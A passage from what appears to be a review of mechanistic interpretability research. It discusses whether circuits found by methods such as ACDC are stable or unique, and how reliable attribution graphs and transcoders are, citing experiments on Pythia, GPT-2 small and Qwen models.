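The main reply comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who argue that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare words from five Pythia models. The circuits had different edges, but those found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained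 to use two separate rules, so they can find distinct mechanisms when they exist.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes this reply for IOI in GPT-2 small. He tried 15,840 combinations of seven analytic choices taken from published software, including the discovery method, the ablation and the metric, and 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Pairs of circuits often succeeded on different prompts, and they agreed barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is full agreement).

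Many of Mahale's circuits were poor, however, so differences between them don't show that good circuits conflict. A third had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Even among circuits of the same size, the main location differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the method, while Mahale changed the method. Both results can be right if repeated runs of one procedure find interchangeable circuits and different procedures do not.

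Some researchers aim for stability instead of uniqueness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and recommend reporting how much it varies. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount. A stable procedure could still find the same wrong circuit every time.

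The XOR study also discusses the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. This seems reasonable for detecting errors, but less so for removing a behaviour, because a second pathway can still produce it.

### Tests of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs change when the prompt is reworded. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) drew graphs for five phrasings of questions with the same answer. For questions about the United States, the Jaccard index of the feature sets was 0.47, so two graphs of equal size would share a little under two-thirds of their features. Individual features were more consistent, with similar activation patterns in every phrasing.

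The features also depend on the random seed used to train the transcoder. One way to measure this is to find each feature's closest match in a second transcoder and average the cosine similarities. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that, by this measure, transcoders trained in the usual way were much more consistent than its own method, which decomposes the model's weights. But it argues that consistency matters less than whether the parts a method finds reflect the model's mechanism.

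*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) links some of the instability to the cutoff that decides which features are active. The paper studies TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the second feature drops to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 2.9. The graph predicts only that the second feature will fall by 0.2, because it keeps the original selection. When Li transferred a graph to an autoencoder with another seed, much of what the graph lost also belonged to features just below the cutoff.

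In autoencoders for Pythia-70M, switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 84% of cases. Li's graph had a median error of 0.739, where predicting no change would score 1. Selecting the features again after the predicted change cut the error to 0.121. But the corrected features were worse at predicting the model's output on subject–verb agreement, because the jumps caused by reselection implied a larger change than the model made. The correction therefore made the graph a more accurate description of the autoencoder, but not of the model. These results come from autoencoders on a tiny model, so the size of the error may be different for cross-layer transcoders.

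A replacement model can also match each layer fairly well and still be inaccurate as a whole. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that transcoders had layer-by-layer errors between those of two alternatives built from the model's own neurons. But when transcoders replaced all the layers together, the resulting predictions were further from the original model's than with any neuron version.

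Even matching outputs would not show that a traced pathway matches the model's computation, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model. Such interventions need good controls. In the probe-prompting study, suppressing random features lowered the output almost as reliably as suppressing the labeled ones, so the drop alone couldn't confirm that a label was correct.

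Yavuz applied stricter controls to a demonstration from Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons chosen from an attribution graph makes it answer "Simba", the main character, while removing 18 random ones does not. Yavuz ran similar experiments on three smaller models, using his own groups of 12 neurons. He replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, and tested this on all 4,096 subsets of each group.

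The full group reversed the model's preference for 28 of 32 questions, and randomly chosen neurons never did. But in one model, four neurons were enough to reverse the preference on the *Lion King* question. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each reversed the preference, mostly when the model had been less confident. The same groups worked on rephrased questions but had little effect on unrelated ones.

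Yavuz also replaced the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question. This still removed 85% to 92% of the median preference for the right answer. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting that answer and didn't require information about Simba.
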